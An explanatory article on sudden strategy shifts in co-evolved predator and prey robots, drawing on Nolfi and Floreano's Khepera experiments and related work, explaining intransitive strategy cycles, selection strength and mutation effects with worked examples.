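# Sudden strategy shifts in evolved predator and prey agents, and what they imply for unexpected behaviour in learned systems

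## How predators and prey are evolved

A strategy shift occurs when one class of behaviour replaces another in an evolving population within a few generations. Robots and simulated agents that evolve as predators and prey show such shifts. For example, the best predators may chase their prey for many generations and then, a few generations later, lie in wait for it instead, even though the rule that scores them has not changed.

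The experiments belong to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve a robot's control program instead of writing it. They start with randomly generated programs, score each one by what the robot does under its control, breed new programs from the best, and repeat. Nolfi and Floreano (2000), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, argue that this suits machines whose behaviour is hard to plan. A robot's movements partly determine what it senses next, so simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and designers who know what behaviour they want can seldom tell which rules would produce it. With selection, they can score the behaviour as a whole without having to specify the rules.

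### One generation, step by step

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano used a small version of the procedure, with one population of 100 predators and another of 100 prey. Each individual starts as a genotype, the string of values that encodes its controller. The controller is the program that turns an agent's sensor readings into movements. Here it is a very small neural network with two output units, one for each wheel.

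Each of the predator's two output units receives 15 signals. Eight come from infrared sensors, which respond to nearby walls and robots, five from simulated light detectors, which register where the prey is in the field of view, and two from the output units themselves a moment earlier. The two units have 30 connections, plus one threshold each. Eight bits encode each of these 32 numbers, so a predator's genotype is 256 bits long. The prey has no vision and needs only 22 numbers, or 176 bits.

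First, a program decodes the string into a network by converting each group of bits into the strength of one connection. In a related experiment, described in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada used five bits for each connection, the first for its sign and the other four for its strength. Changing one bit could therefore make a signal slow a wheel down instead of speeding it up, or alter the connection's strength by one step out of sixteen.

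During a contest, the network read the sensors and set the speed of the two wheels every tenth of a second. The contest ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 500 updates. Nolfi and Floreano used a minimal fitness function, the rule that scores each agent and so determines which agents reproduce. The predator scored 1 and the prey 0 for a catch, and the reverse for an escape. Each agent faced ten opponents, the champions (best-scoring agents) from each of the other side's ten previous generations. The first generation had no past champions to face, so its opponents were chosen at random from the current population.

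Floreano and colleagues used a graded score instead. If x is the number of control cycles before contact, out of a maximum of 500, then

prey: f = mean of x/500  
predator: f = mean of (1 − x/500)

over all of the individual's contests. A prey that lasts 400 cycles earns 0.8 from that contest and leaves the predator 0.2. Neither score contains any hint about how to hunt or flee. Earlier simulations by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller had also counted the distance between the two agents, to encourage pursuit and escape, but on physical robots Floreano and colleagues had no means of knowing that distance exactly.

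After the test, Nolfi and Floreano ranked each population by score and selected the best 20 of its 100 individuals to leave five copies each. They then mutated the copies. Each bit had a 0.02 probability of substitution, so a predator's string underwent about five substitutions on average and a prey's string three or four. The mutated copies became the next generation. Nolfi and Floreano ran this process for 100 generations and repeated the whole run ten times from different random genotypes.

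Individual robots do not learn in this basic procedure. A controller's connections stay fixed through all of the robot's contests, and all change between generations comes from copying errors and the choice of which controllers to copy.

Floreano and colleagues also used crossover, in which two parents exchange parts of their strings, but Nolfi and Floreano dropped it after earlier runs with different crossover rates had shown no significant difference. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) replaces the ranking with a different method. The program makes 40 slightly altered versions of a parent, scores them all, uses the scores to estimate which changes raise fitness, and changes the parent accordingly. Each version's fitness is still its average score against ten different opponents, as in 1998, and this is the part that matters for strategy shifts.

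### A fixed task and a moving opponent

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, describes the same loop of decoding, scoring, copying and mutating, and adds that as it repeats "the population should ascend to higher and higher levels of fitness". That is a fair expectation as long as the task doesn't change, as in the pursuit game in Koza's *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents* (1991). Koza bred programs for a pursuer that moved about one and a half times as fast as its evader, and scored each program by the total time it took to capture the evader from ten starting positions. The evader always followed its best strategy, which in this simple game is to run straight away from the pursuer. Because every program in every generation faced that same evader, a better score in generation 40 than in generation 10 meant a better pursuer.

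Competitive co-evolution is the evolution of two populations in which each one's score depends on the other. Koza defined it in the same paper: each population serves as the environment of the other, and an individual's "relative fitness" comes from testing it against the individuals on the opposing side. One can write this as an average. Let m(a, b) be the result that agent a obtains in a contest with opponent b, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let b₁ to bₙ be the current opponents. Then

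f(a) = [m(a, b₁) + m(a, b₂) + … + m(a, bₙ)] / n

An agent's score depends on the other population through the list of opponents, b₁ to bₙ. The contest and the averaging stay the same throughout, but the list changes every generation. Suppose a predator can catch prey that flee along the walls but not prey that circle in the open. If eight of its ten opponents flee along the walls, it scores 0.8. If only two do in a later generation, a predator with the same genotype scores 0.2 and probably leaves no offspring.

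Something similar happened in the simulations Reynolds describes in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994). He evolved programs that steered simulated vehicles in games of tag, and scored each program by the share of time it was not "it". In one run, with 5,000 programs and equal speeds for both players, some of the most effective early pursuers drove in loops or crept erratically towards their target. They were poor pursuers by any absolute standard, but they did well enough to spread because the population was full of evaders that wandered about. Later, better evaders appeared that went straight ahead if the pursuer was behind them and otherwise turned at random. Once these evaders were common, even much improved pursuers achieved only mediocre results. Reynolds knew the optimal strategy for his game, and he remarks that a program's fitness did not depend on how close it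 came to that strategy, only on how it did against the others then in the population.

The experimenter decides which opponents each agent faces. Testing 100 predators against all 100 prey takes 10,000 contests in each generation, while testing them against ten champions takes 1,000. Reynolds drew six opponents at random from the same population and played four games against each. A sample this small measures fitness only roughly, and he worried that a mediocre program with lucky draws might take over. He therefore made half of the removals without regard to fitness, so that even the top scorer could be removed and a winning strategy had to keep winning.

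### The Red Queen effect and the arms race

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape. Each combination of traits is a point on a map, the height at that point is the reproductive success those traits bring, and selection moves a population uphill. When the task is fixed, the landscape does not change. Floreano and colleagues contrast this with competitive co-evolution, in which each change in one population reshapes the other's landscape, so a trait that brought success a few generations ago may have become useless. They call this reshaping the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

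The name "Red Queen" entered biology as part of an explanation for a pattern in extinctions. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) recounts how Van Valen found in the fossil record that, within a group of organisms, a species' chance of extinction hardly depends on how long it has already existed. If N₀ species start out together, roughly N₀e^(−λt) remain after time t, with a constant rate λ. This is odd if adaptation makes species better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are also evolving, so no advantage lasts. Other researchers soon questioned how general the pattern is, and one rival account gives more weight to climate and other physical causes. The robot experiments don't depend on the outcome of that dispute, because with two populations and a score such as f(a), the effect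 follows from how the score is defined.

Because predators and prey evolve against each other, their fitness scores can be misleading. If both improve at the same pace, the scores may stay level for many generations. Nolfi and Floreano point out that during such a flat stretch, each side may be changing in close response to the other.

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs describe an arms race in which an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, leading to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be runaway escalation. Under what they call the life-dinner principle, a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weaker selection. Rabbits are under stronger selection than foxes in this race because a rabbit that loses is killed, while a fox that loses only misses a meal.

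In artificial evolution, an arms race is a run of generations in which both populations refine their strategies and beat more and more opponents. This would let evolution start with an easy task and progress to a hard one. If the task is hard from the outset, such as catching one very skilful prey, every random controller in the first generation scores zero and selection has no differences to act on. If both populations start out equally incompetent, a clumsy predator will catch some clumsy prey, and the task becomes harder as the prey improve, with the selection criterion unchanged. Nolfi and Floreano add that a varied set of opponents can be partly beaten in many different ways, which gives selection more to choose from, and that constantly changing opponents may prevent a population from getting stuck at a local optimum.

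All this is a hypothesis, and Dawkins and Krebs themselves listed several ways an arms race can end. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach an optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle on a local optimum that suits each of them, as flowers and bees have done. Or the race may have no stable end and cycle continuously. Extinction cannot occur in the robot experiments described above, because the experimenter restores both populations to full size in every generation. According to Nolfi and Pagliuca, the pioneering attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in a limit cycle, in which similar strategies disappear and return over and over.

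### Why pursuit and evasion became the standard test

Pursuit is a convenient task for studying co-evolution because the score is easy to define. The experimenter only needs to record whether, or when, one agent touched the other, and the opponents make the task difficult. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics* (1997) reports that robots under such a score evolved to avoid obstacles, track a target by sight and distinguish the other robot from a wall, without any effort to design the fitness function.

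Miller and Cliff (1994) argued in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* that pursuit and evasion merit scientific study. Conflicts over approach and avoidance are common wherever animals move, and they may be the simplest kind of behavioural co-evolution. They are also demanding, because a controller must act in real time against an opponent that exploits every delay or error.

Much of Miller and Cliff's review concerns protean behaviour, meaning behaviour whose unpredictability helps the animal, such as the zigzag of a fleeing rabbit. They cite a field comparison in which moths that tumbled erratically when a bat approached escaped 40% more often than moths that did not.

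Mathematicians had also studied pursuit for decades, largely for air combat, and had proved that the best strategy in many such games includes some randomness. These solutions become hard to derive once the game is realistically complex. Reynolds could compare his evolved players with an optimal one only because his vehicles had no momentum and could turn by any angle instantly. Nobody has a formula for the best strategy when robots have mass, narrow vision and noisy sensors, but simulated evolution is one way to find out what kinds of hunting and fleeing are possible.

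The first simulations date from the early to mid 1990s. Koza evolved a pursuer against a fixed opponent in 1991, but he demonstrated co-evolution on a different problem, a simple board-like game of discrete moves. In 1994 Reynolds evolved players of tag that competed within a single population, and Karl Sims, in work that Reynolds describes, evolved the bodies and behaviour of simulated creatures that fought for control of an object. In 1995 and 1996 Cliff and Miller followed up their review with simulated pursuers and evaders whose eyes could also evolve. According to Floreano and colleagues, some of the evolved agents could beat opponents from about a hundred generations earlier, but the work was harder than expected and not every run produced competent pursuers and evaders. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada then moved the contest to a pair of real robots in a small walled arena.

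## A robot experiment in which prey and predators kept changing strategy

Nolfi and Floreano ran their 1998 experiment in simulation, but modelled it closely on the Khepera, a real miniature robot with two wheels. They gave the predator vision and the prey a top speed of 160 mm per second, twice the predator's. The arena was a square 47 cm wide with high white walls. The prey carried a black knob that stood out against the walls, so the predator could see it from anywhere in the arena if it faced the right way.

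The predator's camera covered only 36 degrees, divided into five sectors with one simulated light detector each. The detector whose sector contained the darkest point switched on, so the network received the rough direction of the prey but no direct reading of its distance.

The prey had no camera and relied on infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, with a range of 3 to 4 cm. On the physical robots, Floreano and colleagues found that these sensors detected a wall at about 3 cm but another robot at only about 1 cm, because a robot's smaller surface reflects less infrared light. The prey had no sensors at its rear left or rear right, so it could not detect anything coming from those directions.

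In all ten runs of 100 generations, each robot competed against ten recent champions and scored 1 or 0 in each contest. Contests began with the robots half the arena's width apart, facing in random directions, and lasted at most 50 seconds.

### Four ways to hunt or flee

When they watched the champions of successive generations, Nolfi and Floreano saw the same few kinds of behaviour come and go in all ten runs. They sorted them into four strategies, two for each side:

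- **Chasing (A1):** the predator tracks the prey and drives at it.
- **Lying in wait (A2):** the predator keeps track of the prey but stays in more or less the same area, and attacks only when the prey is in a particular position.
- **Hiding (B1):** the prey stands still or stays close to a wall, and tries to escape only when its infrared sensors detect the predator.
- **Running (B2):** the prey drives fast around the arena, avoiding the walls and the predator.

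Each strategy usually beats one of the opposing strategies and loses to the other, for reasons that come down to speed and sensor range.

Predators that chase beat prey that hide by staying still. The robots start about 23 cm apart, and a predator at full speed covers that distance in three seconds, so a stationary prey gets very little warning, and none if the predator comes from a blind side. Staying near a wall helps the prey somewhat, because predators usually keep away from walls to avoid crashing.

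Running beats chasing because the prey is twice as fast. A predator that drives towards a running prey has little chance of reaching it.

Lying in wait works better than chasing because the prey comes to the predator. At full speed the prey travels 16 mm between wheel updates, farther than the physical sensors could detect another robot, so it may hit the predator before it can turn away. Floreano and Nolfi, in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, describe an extreme case, which they call a "spider" strategy, from an earlier version of the experiment. The predator slowly backed towards a wall and waited there for prey speeding along it. The prey's sensors responded well to the white wall but poorly to the small dark robot in front of it.

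Hiding beats lying in wait because neither robot approaches the other. The time runs out, and the prey scores 1.

These four relations form a closed loop. Whichever pair of strategies the two populations are using, the losing side would do better with its other strategy, and according to Nolfi and Floreano it can often switch with a limited number of genetic changes.

### When the shifts happened

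Nolfi and Floreano say when strategies changed in only one of the ten runs, the run where predators and prey performed best. They report that the prey gave up running after 15 generations and the predators gave up lying in wait after 28, so these changes happened at about generations 36 and 38.

| Generation | Change among the champions |
|---|---|
| 10 | Predators start lying in wait |
| 21 | Prey start running |
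| about 36 | Prey stop running |
| about 38 | Predators change to chasing |
| 57 | Predators lie in wait again |
| 58 | Prey run again |
| 98 | Prey run again, after another break with no published date |

Nolfi and Floreano conclude that the prey generally drive the cycle. After several generations with one strategy, the prey suddenly shift to the other, which forces the predators to change too. The events around generations 36 to 38 fit this account. The prey stopped running, which made lying in wait ineffective, and two generations later the predators were chasing.

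Other changes fit the loop less well. At generation 57 the predators changed first, one generation ahead of the prey. At generation 21 the prey started running although the predators were already lying in wait, a strategy that should beat running. One run is not enough to establish how often the prey change first, but the timing suggests that the loop describes a tendency that a population may depart from for many generations.

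The other evidence comes from the master tournament, a test that Nolfi and Floreano held after each run. The champion of every generation met the opposing champions of all 100 generations, for a score between 0 and 100. If both sides had improved steadily, late champions would have beaten almost all earlier opponents. In the best run, the scores rose for a while and then sometimes dropped suddenly. Nolfi and Floreano explain that a good strategy was often replaced by one that had an advantage over the current opponents but was much less effective in the long run. Nolfi and Pagliuca call this "apparent progress", because the agents get better against their current opponents and worse against strategies that those opponents will adopt later.

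The rises and drops came in different generations in different runs, so the average over the ten runs did not increase. In the best run, predators did about as well against later generations of prey as against earlier ones.

The outcome of these tournament contests depended mainly on the prey's generation and much less on the predator's. Nolfi and Floreano see this as a sign that the prey drive the cycle. The result is good evidence that the prey's behaviour varied more between periods, but weaker evidence about which side changed first, since a table of wins and losses does not show what prompted a change.

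The shifts did not depend on the 1-or-0 score. Floreano and Nolfi saw a similar sequence in the earlier version of the experiment, which used a graded score based on the time to contact. At generation 20 the prey followed the walls. At generation 70 they turned on the spot and backed away quickly when the predator attacked, and by generation 90 they were speeding along the walls again. The predators of about generation 90 scored fairly well against their current opponents but could hardly catch the champion prey of generations 0 to 10, 35 to 50 or 70 to 80. Floreano and Nolfi continued this run to 500 generations, and the two populations' scores kept oscillating.

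### Where the four-strategy picture is too simple

Nolfi and Floreano warn that the runs are more complicated than the loop. Each strategy is a class of similar behaviours. For example, a predator can approach its prey in many ways, and some may be more likely to succeed than others against the same opponent. Outcomes are probabilistic, so "chasing beats hiding" means that chasing usually wins. Some strategies are also easier to discover or rediscover than others.

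A population also contains several strategies at any one time, although it tends to converge on one. The dates in the table come from the champions, and a champion may use a new strategy before most of its population does. A gap of one generation between the two sides, like the one at generations 57 and 58, may therefore not mean much.

Nolfi and Floreano plotted the champions by average speed and average distance from the opponent. The prey formed two distinct groups, while the predators were spread along a continuum from clear chasing to clear lying in wait. For predators near the middle, the timing of a shift depends on where the observer divides the two strategies. The researchers say they chose these measures subjectively, to illustrate differences they had already seen, so the plot does not independently test their classification.

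Some prey combined the two strategies, circling until the predator came near and then fleeing at speed. In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano suggest that these hybrids were replaced by whichever pure strategy worked better against the predators of the time.

### The same contest on physical robots

A simulated robot may succeed with a trick that would fail in a real arena, so Floreano and colleagues also evolved the two populations on a pair of physical Kheperas. To keep the time manageable, they used 20 individuals on each side, 25 generations, and opponents from the five preceding generations. The run still took about 40 hours. Hanging cables with rotating contacts supplied power and data while letting the robots turn freely. In exploratory experiments, the camera had refreshed its image more slowly in dim light and the prey had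 exploited this, so the researchers put a lamp above the arena.

At generation 13 the prey moved quickly around the arena, while the predator turned on the spot and attacked only when the prey was within a certain range. The predator had no sensor that could measure this distance, so Floreano and colleagues examined its controller. They found that it used the speed at which the prey moved across the predator's field of view.

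By generation 20, the prey was spinning in place and dodging when the predator came close. The predator made a small circle after each miss and attacked again, until by chance it hit the prey on a side without sensors. At generation 22, the prey was again driving fast along the walls. The prey champions had therefore switched escape strategies within two generations.

The physical robots showed only some of the strategies seen in simulation, and no new ones. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is much greater in a real arena and eliminates brittle solutions that remain stable in a simulator. Their simulator used sensor readings recorded from a real robot at 20 distances from a wall and 180 angles at each distance, plus a second set recorded the same way in front of another robot. Even so, they note that individuals evolved in simulation behaved differently when transferred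 to the physical robots.

In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) write that in the experiments they review, including this one, evolved controllers behaved on real robots as they had in simulation. The earlier, more detailed account contradicts this for individual controllers. But both accounts report that the populations went through similar changes in simulation and on real robots, which matters more here. Floreano and Keller count ten simulated runs and three on physical robots, and report that strategies cycled in both and none remained stable over time.

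They also describe one simulated run in detail. The first robots mostly turned on the spot. The prey then began to move fast, and over generations the predators learned to intercept them. Next the prey waited for the predator and backed away as it approached. Some generations later the prey were racing along the walls, and the predators responded with the spider strategy. The prey then returned to a different form of waiting. They rotated quickly in place, which made an approach from a blind side less likely, and backed away with most of their sensors facing the predator.

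### What counts as a strategy shift

More exactly, a strategy shift occurs when one class of behaviour replaces another as the prevailing one in a population within a few generations, while the fitness function stays the same. An observer can identify a shift by classifying the behaviour of each generation's champion and looking for a change that takes much less time than the old and new strategies each last.

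"A few" generations has no fixed cutoff, but strategies lasted much longer than the changes between them. In the best run of 1998, the two strategies with known durations lasted 15 and 28 generations, while one changeover on the physical robots took at most two. The prey's return to running at generation 98 is a less certain case, because the run ended almost immediately afterwards, before it was clear whether the strategy would last.

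Deciding whether two behaviours belong to different classes also takes judgement. One sensible test is whether they lose to different opponents. Running and hiding pass this test because running loses to a predator that waits, while hiding loses to one that chases. Two slightly different ways of driving around the arena probably would not pass.

If predators chase for 50 generations and get steadily better at it, they have refined a strategy without replacing it. To tell refinement from replacement, Floreano and Nolfi compared the genotypes of each population's champions across all generations, counting the positions at which their bit strings differed. They found periods in which successive champions were almost identical, separated by narrow bands of much greater difference, which they interpret as abrupt changes of strategy. Gradual genetic change was quite rare.

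The genotypes are only indirect evidence of changes in behaviour, because changing one important bit may alter behaviour more than changing ten unimportant ones. However, only champions from nearby generations had similar genotypes, so when a population returned to an old strategy, it probably used different connection strengths.

A jump in the score does not prove a shift in strategy either. On the physical robots, the champions' scores rose and fell between generations 9 and 16, but these swings did not appear when the same champions faced opponents from every generation in the master tournament. Floreano and colleagues conclude that the two sides were so closely matched that small differences in behaviour had large effects on the score.

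On the physical robots, the predators' performance fell after generation 20 because they had temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls. For a few generations they had found and approached the prey so quickly that they did not need this ability, and selection did little to preserve it. When the prey switched back to following the walls, a predator that missed its target was likely to crash, so scores dropped even though the predators had not adopted a new way of hunting.

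A strategy shift is a change between generations. A predator that turns on the spot and then attacks has not changed strategy, because a single fixed network produces both movements in response to different sensor readings. Nor has a robot whose connections change during a contest, as they did in some of Floreano and Nolfi's other runs. This is lifetime adaptation, which changes an agent's behaviour through its own experience without altering the genotype it passes on.

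### Prey that stopped hiding in corners

*A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World* (Chen and Gao, 2020) reports a change of strategy in a rather different contest. Chen and Gao evolved three predators against one prey in a simulated arena four metres square. The robots were models of the Robobo, a wheeled base that carries a smartphone as its camera. Each predator's network received only the prey's horizontal position and apparent size in the camera image, plus a signal from one infrared sensor. The prey received its own position and the distance and direction of every predator. Chen and Gao call the prey "all-knowing" and gave it this advantage hoping that a better prey would produce better predators.

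The experiment used populations of 20 and ran for 100 generations. The prey's score was the share of a 30-second contest that it survived, and each predator's score was higher the closer it was to the prey at the end. The networks evolved through a method called NEAT, which could change their structure as well as the strengths of their connections.

In generations 0 to 19, the prey's best strategy was to go to a corner, which delayed capture. Between generations 20 and 39, it developed a strategy of slipping through the gap between a predator and the wall, which first succeeded at generation 24. From generation 40 onwards, it tried various escape paths, but its performance changed little.

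Going to a corner and slipping past a predator are different kinds of behaviour, so this may well have been a strategy shift. But the evidence is weaker than in the 1998 experiment. Chen and Gao describe the behaviour in blocks of about twenty generations, so it is hard to tell how quickly one strategy replaced the other. They also say they cherry-picked the trajectories to show behaviour becoming more complicated. All of these trajectories came from contests with the predators of generation 41, so a prey from, say, generation 10 may have behaved differently against the predators of its own time.

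Chen and Gao also do not report that the prey ever returned to the corners. In their master tournament, later generations tended to do better against early opponents, although the predators stopped improving at around generation 50. This looks more like an arms race than a cycle. One likely reason is that Chen and Gao drew opponents at random from all earlier generations, while Nolfi and Floreano had used only the last ten.

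Chen and Gao tested their evolved predators on physical robots, but they could not include the all-knowing prey because a real robot has no access to the exact positions of the others. People steered the prey from a keyboard. These human-controlled prey survived for an average of 8.43 seconds in simulation and 21.59 seconds in the real arena, where the predators received camera images less often and sometimes turned too far as a result. The test showed how well the predators' pursuit transferred to physical robots, but not whether the prey's change of strategy would also occur there.

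## Why the change is sudden and not gradual

Evolution usually accumulates small improvements, yet a strategy can last 28 generations and then disappear within a few. This has three likely causes. First, the strategies beat one another in a circle, so a modest change in the mix of opponents can reverse which one scores best. Second, selection in these experiments is so strong that one successful mutant can take over a population almost at once. Third, changing a few bits of a genotype may produce a completely different behaviour. The circle and the strong selection are features of the robot experiment itself, while most of the evidence on small genetic changes comes from other models.

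### A circle of strategies

Each number below is the chance that the prey escapes. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they follow the pattern of wins and losses that Nolfi and Floreano describe.

| | Predator chases (A1) | Predator lies in wait (A2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prey hides (B1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Prey runs (B2) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The predator's chance of a catch is 1 minus the number in the table. Suppose at first all predators chase and all prey hide.

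1. Prey that run escape 80% of the time instead of 30%, so running spreads.
2. Against running prey, a predator that chases catches 20% and one that lies in wait catches 60%, so lying in wait spreads.
3. Against waiting predators, running prey escape 40% of the time and hiding prey 90%, so hiding returns.
4. Against hiding prey, waiting predators catch 10% and chasing predators 70%, so chasing returns and the circle is complete.

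There is one mixture at which neither side gains by changing strategy. If half the predators lie in wait, hiding and running both give the prey a 0.6 chance of escape. If 60% of the prey run, both ways of hunting catch 40% of the prey. But selection does little to keep the populations at this mixture, because each side's two strategies score the same there. If running becomes more common by chance, selection corrects the increase only after the predators have responded, and by then the prey may have moved further from the mixture.

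In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) simulated two populations playing rock-paper-scissors. In their first study, each genotype had three whole numbers giving the percentage chance of playing each move. The best strategy is to play all three equally often, and a genotype of 33, 33 and 34 comes very close to it. The populations cycled anyway, with a period of about 40 generations, because whenever one population was biased towards a move, the other gained by exploiting that bias.

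Such a circle is called intransitivity. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) explains that A may beat B and B may beat C, yet C may still beat A. In rock-paper-scissors, the circle has three links, and any two strategies can meet. Predators in the robot contest never meet other predators, so their circle has four links and alternates between the two populations.

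Watson and Pollack studied intransitivity in simple "number games", without robots or controllers. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give the rule of the intransitive one. Each player is a pair of numbers. When two players meet, only the number on which they are closer counts, and the player with the higher value wins. For example:

- (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), because their second numbers are closer and 2 is higher than 1.
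- (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because their first numbers are closer and 0 is higher than −1.
- (2, 1) beats (0, 0), because their second numbers are closer and 1 is higher than 0.

If a population started at (2, 1) and always moved to the pair that beat its current one, it would return to (2, 1) after three steps. Every step would look like an improvement, although the first two would lower the sum of the numbers from 3 to 1 and then to 0.

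However, a circle in the rules doesn't always produce a cycle in the population. Funes and Pujals proved this for a very simple search, in which a slightly mutated copy replaces a single player whenever the copy wins. In this numbers game, the search makes steady progress towards higher values of both numbers. Some winning mutants lower one number by more than they raise the other, but mutants that raise both outweigh them on average. The search becomes a random walk only if the winning directions cancel out exactly.

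Oscillation can also occur without intransitivity. Watson and Pollack report that it may occur merely because strategies have several dimensions, or because a player's success against its opponents differs from its quality by an outside measure. Richter (2015), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, therefore distinguishes a circle in a single round of a game from a cycle across generations, and describes the circle's effect on progress as ambiguous.

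The robot contest is a good candidate for cycling because none of its four strategies is equivalent to raising both numbers. Each one loses to something the other side can do. But this explains only why the populations keep changing, which they could in principle do slowly.

### A gradual change in opponents can reverse the ranking

Each prey in the 1998 experiment faced ten predators. Let x be the share of these ten that lie in wait. With the illustrative odds, the expected scores are

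hiding: 0.3(1 − x) + 0.9x = 0.3 + 0.6x  
running: 0.8(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.8 − 0.4x

The two are equal at x = 0.5.

| Opponents that lie in wait | Hiding scores | Running scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Both scores change steadily. Each extra waiting predator raises the score for hiding by 0.06 and lowers the score for running by 0.04. But Nolfi and Floreano chose parents by rank, so selection depends on which score is higher, and this reverses at the halfway point. If luck did not affect the scores, all the parents in a population with plenty of both types would be runners when four predators wait and hiders when six do.

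Chance makes the reversal less sharp, because each prey gets only ten results of 1 or 0. In a population of 50 hiders and 50 runners where the best 20 reproduce, the same odds would give an average of about 15 runners among the parents when four opponents lie in wait, but only about 6 when six do. Changing two opponents out of ten is still enough to turn runners from a large majority of the parents into a minority.

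The list of opponents changes gradually even if the predators change suddenly. It contained the champions of the previous ten generations, so if every predator champion from some generation onwards lay in wait, the number of waiting opponents would rise by one per generation. In the example, hiding would overtake running six generations after the predators switched.

The dates from the best run of 1998 only partly fit this. With the illustrative odds, chasing would have become the better choice about five generations after the prey stopped running. The actual gap was about two generations, from about generation 36 to 38, which is plausible if chasing had a bigger advantage against hiding prey than in the table.

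The next step took much longer. Running beats chasing, but the prey did not run again until generation 58, some 20 generations after the predators had started to chase. If the predators chased throughout, all ten opponents on the prey's list were chasers by about generation 48, so the slow turnover of the list cannot explain the whole delay. Perhaps the hybrid prey, which circled and then fled, did well enough in the meantime, or a good runner took a long time to appear by mutation.

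### How fast a winner can spread

Once a better strategy appears, strong selection can spread it quickly. The best 20 of the 100 individuals left five offspring each. Suppose one prey has a new strategy that always puts it among the best 20, and its offspring inherit the strategy. After one round of reproduction there are 5 such prey, and after two there are 25. Prey with the strategy then take all 20 parent places, so after the third round all 100 prey have it.

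Mutation slows the spread of a new strategy. Each of the 176 bits in a prey's genotype had a 0.02 chance of changing, so offspring had about 3.5 changes on average. The chance that no bit changed was 0.98¹⁷⁶, or about 3%. The spread of a strategy therefore depends on how often it survives a few random changes. The next table shows the expected number of prey with the new strategy, assuming that they always rank in the best 20 and that no others discover it independently.

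| Offspring that keep the strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 2.5 | 6 | 16 | 39 | 50 |
| One in five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If half the offspring lose the strategy, it takes five rounds to reach its maximum of half the population. If only one in five offspring keeps it, each parent just replaces itself, and if fewer do, the strategy tends to die out even though it wins its contests.

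This limits how fragile a strategy can be. If a strategy depends on m particular bits and changing any of them destroys it, an offspring keeps it with probability 0.98ᵐ, which is one half when m is about 34 and one fifth when m is about 80. A strategy that lasts for many generations must therefore leave a large part of the genotype free to vary. In real controllers, a change may weaken a strategy without destroying it, but the calculation suggests that many mutations had little effect on which strategy a robot used.

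A new strategy also needs a clear advantage to spread at full speed. Suppose a population of runners contains a single hider, and six of its ten opponents lie in wait. The hider has a higher expected score than the runners, but with only ten contests it would be among the best 20 about 40% of the time, so it would leave two offspring on average instead of five. If all ten opponents lay in wait, it would almost certainly be selected.

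In Cartlidge and Bullock's first study, stronger selection generally led to shorter cycles, and so did a higher mutation rate. They chose each parent as the winner of a small tournament among randomly chosen players, so a larger tournament meant stronger selection. The evidence for the robots is less direct, because the dates of the shifts come from the champions, and the population as a whole probably changed more slowly.

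A fast takeover by runners also leaves few hiders to multiply when conditions change, so a mutation may have to produce hiding again. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, warn that a lack of diversity in highly intransitive games can lead to this kind of cycle-chasing. They add that a population may lose a feature it needs against one type of opponent if such opponents disappear.

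### Small genetic changes and large changes in behaviour

For a new strategy to appear suddenly, mutation must be able to produce it in one or a few steps. The robots' controllers make this plausible. Each of the two output units multiplies its incoming signals by their connection strengths, adds them up, adjusts the total by a threshold and passes it through an S-shaped curve to set a wheel's speed. A moderate change in a connection's strength makes almost no difference where the curve is flat, but where it is steep the same change may alter the speed a great deal or even reverse the wheel.

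Movement can then amplify the difference. A prey driving towards a wall at its full speed of 160 mm per second, and sensing it at 3 cm, has less than 0.2 seconds to turn, which is about two controller updates. A slightly stronger turning response might let it miss the wall and keep circling the arena for the remaining time, while with a slightly weaker one it might hit the wall and stay there. An observer would call the first robot a runner and might call the second a very poor hider, although their controllers are almost identical.

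The encoding is another source of jumps. If the eight bits for a connection form an ordinary binary number, flipping the lowest bit changes the connection's strength by 1/256 of the range, while flipping the highest changes it by half the range.

This shows how a small mutation could change a robot's strategy, but not that such mutations caused the observed shifts. To explain the cycle, Nolfi and Floreano assumed that a population's two strategies are genetically similar, so that either can easily change into the other. They also suggested that if no single strategy works against every opponent, selection will favour individuals predisposed to change in certain directions.

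The champions' behaviour gives this some support, but only for the prey. The prey fall into two distinct groups, as one would expect if intermediate behaviour were rare or short-lived. The predators' behaviour forms a continuum, so at least some of their changes could have been gradual.

Floreano and Nolfi found large genetic differences between champions on either side of a shift, which are harder to explain by a single small mutation. The new champion may have come from a different family line that had been in the population for some time without producing a winner. Then the change of champion would be sudden, but the genetic differences could have built up slowly. A direct test would be to take champions from just before a shift, change their bits one at a time and count how many of the resulting robots use the other strategy.

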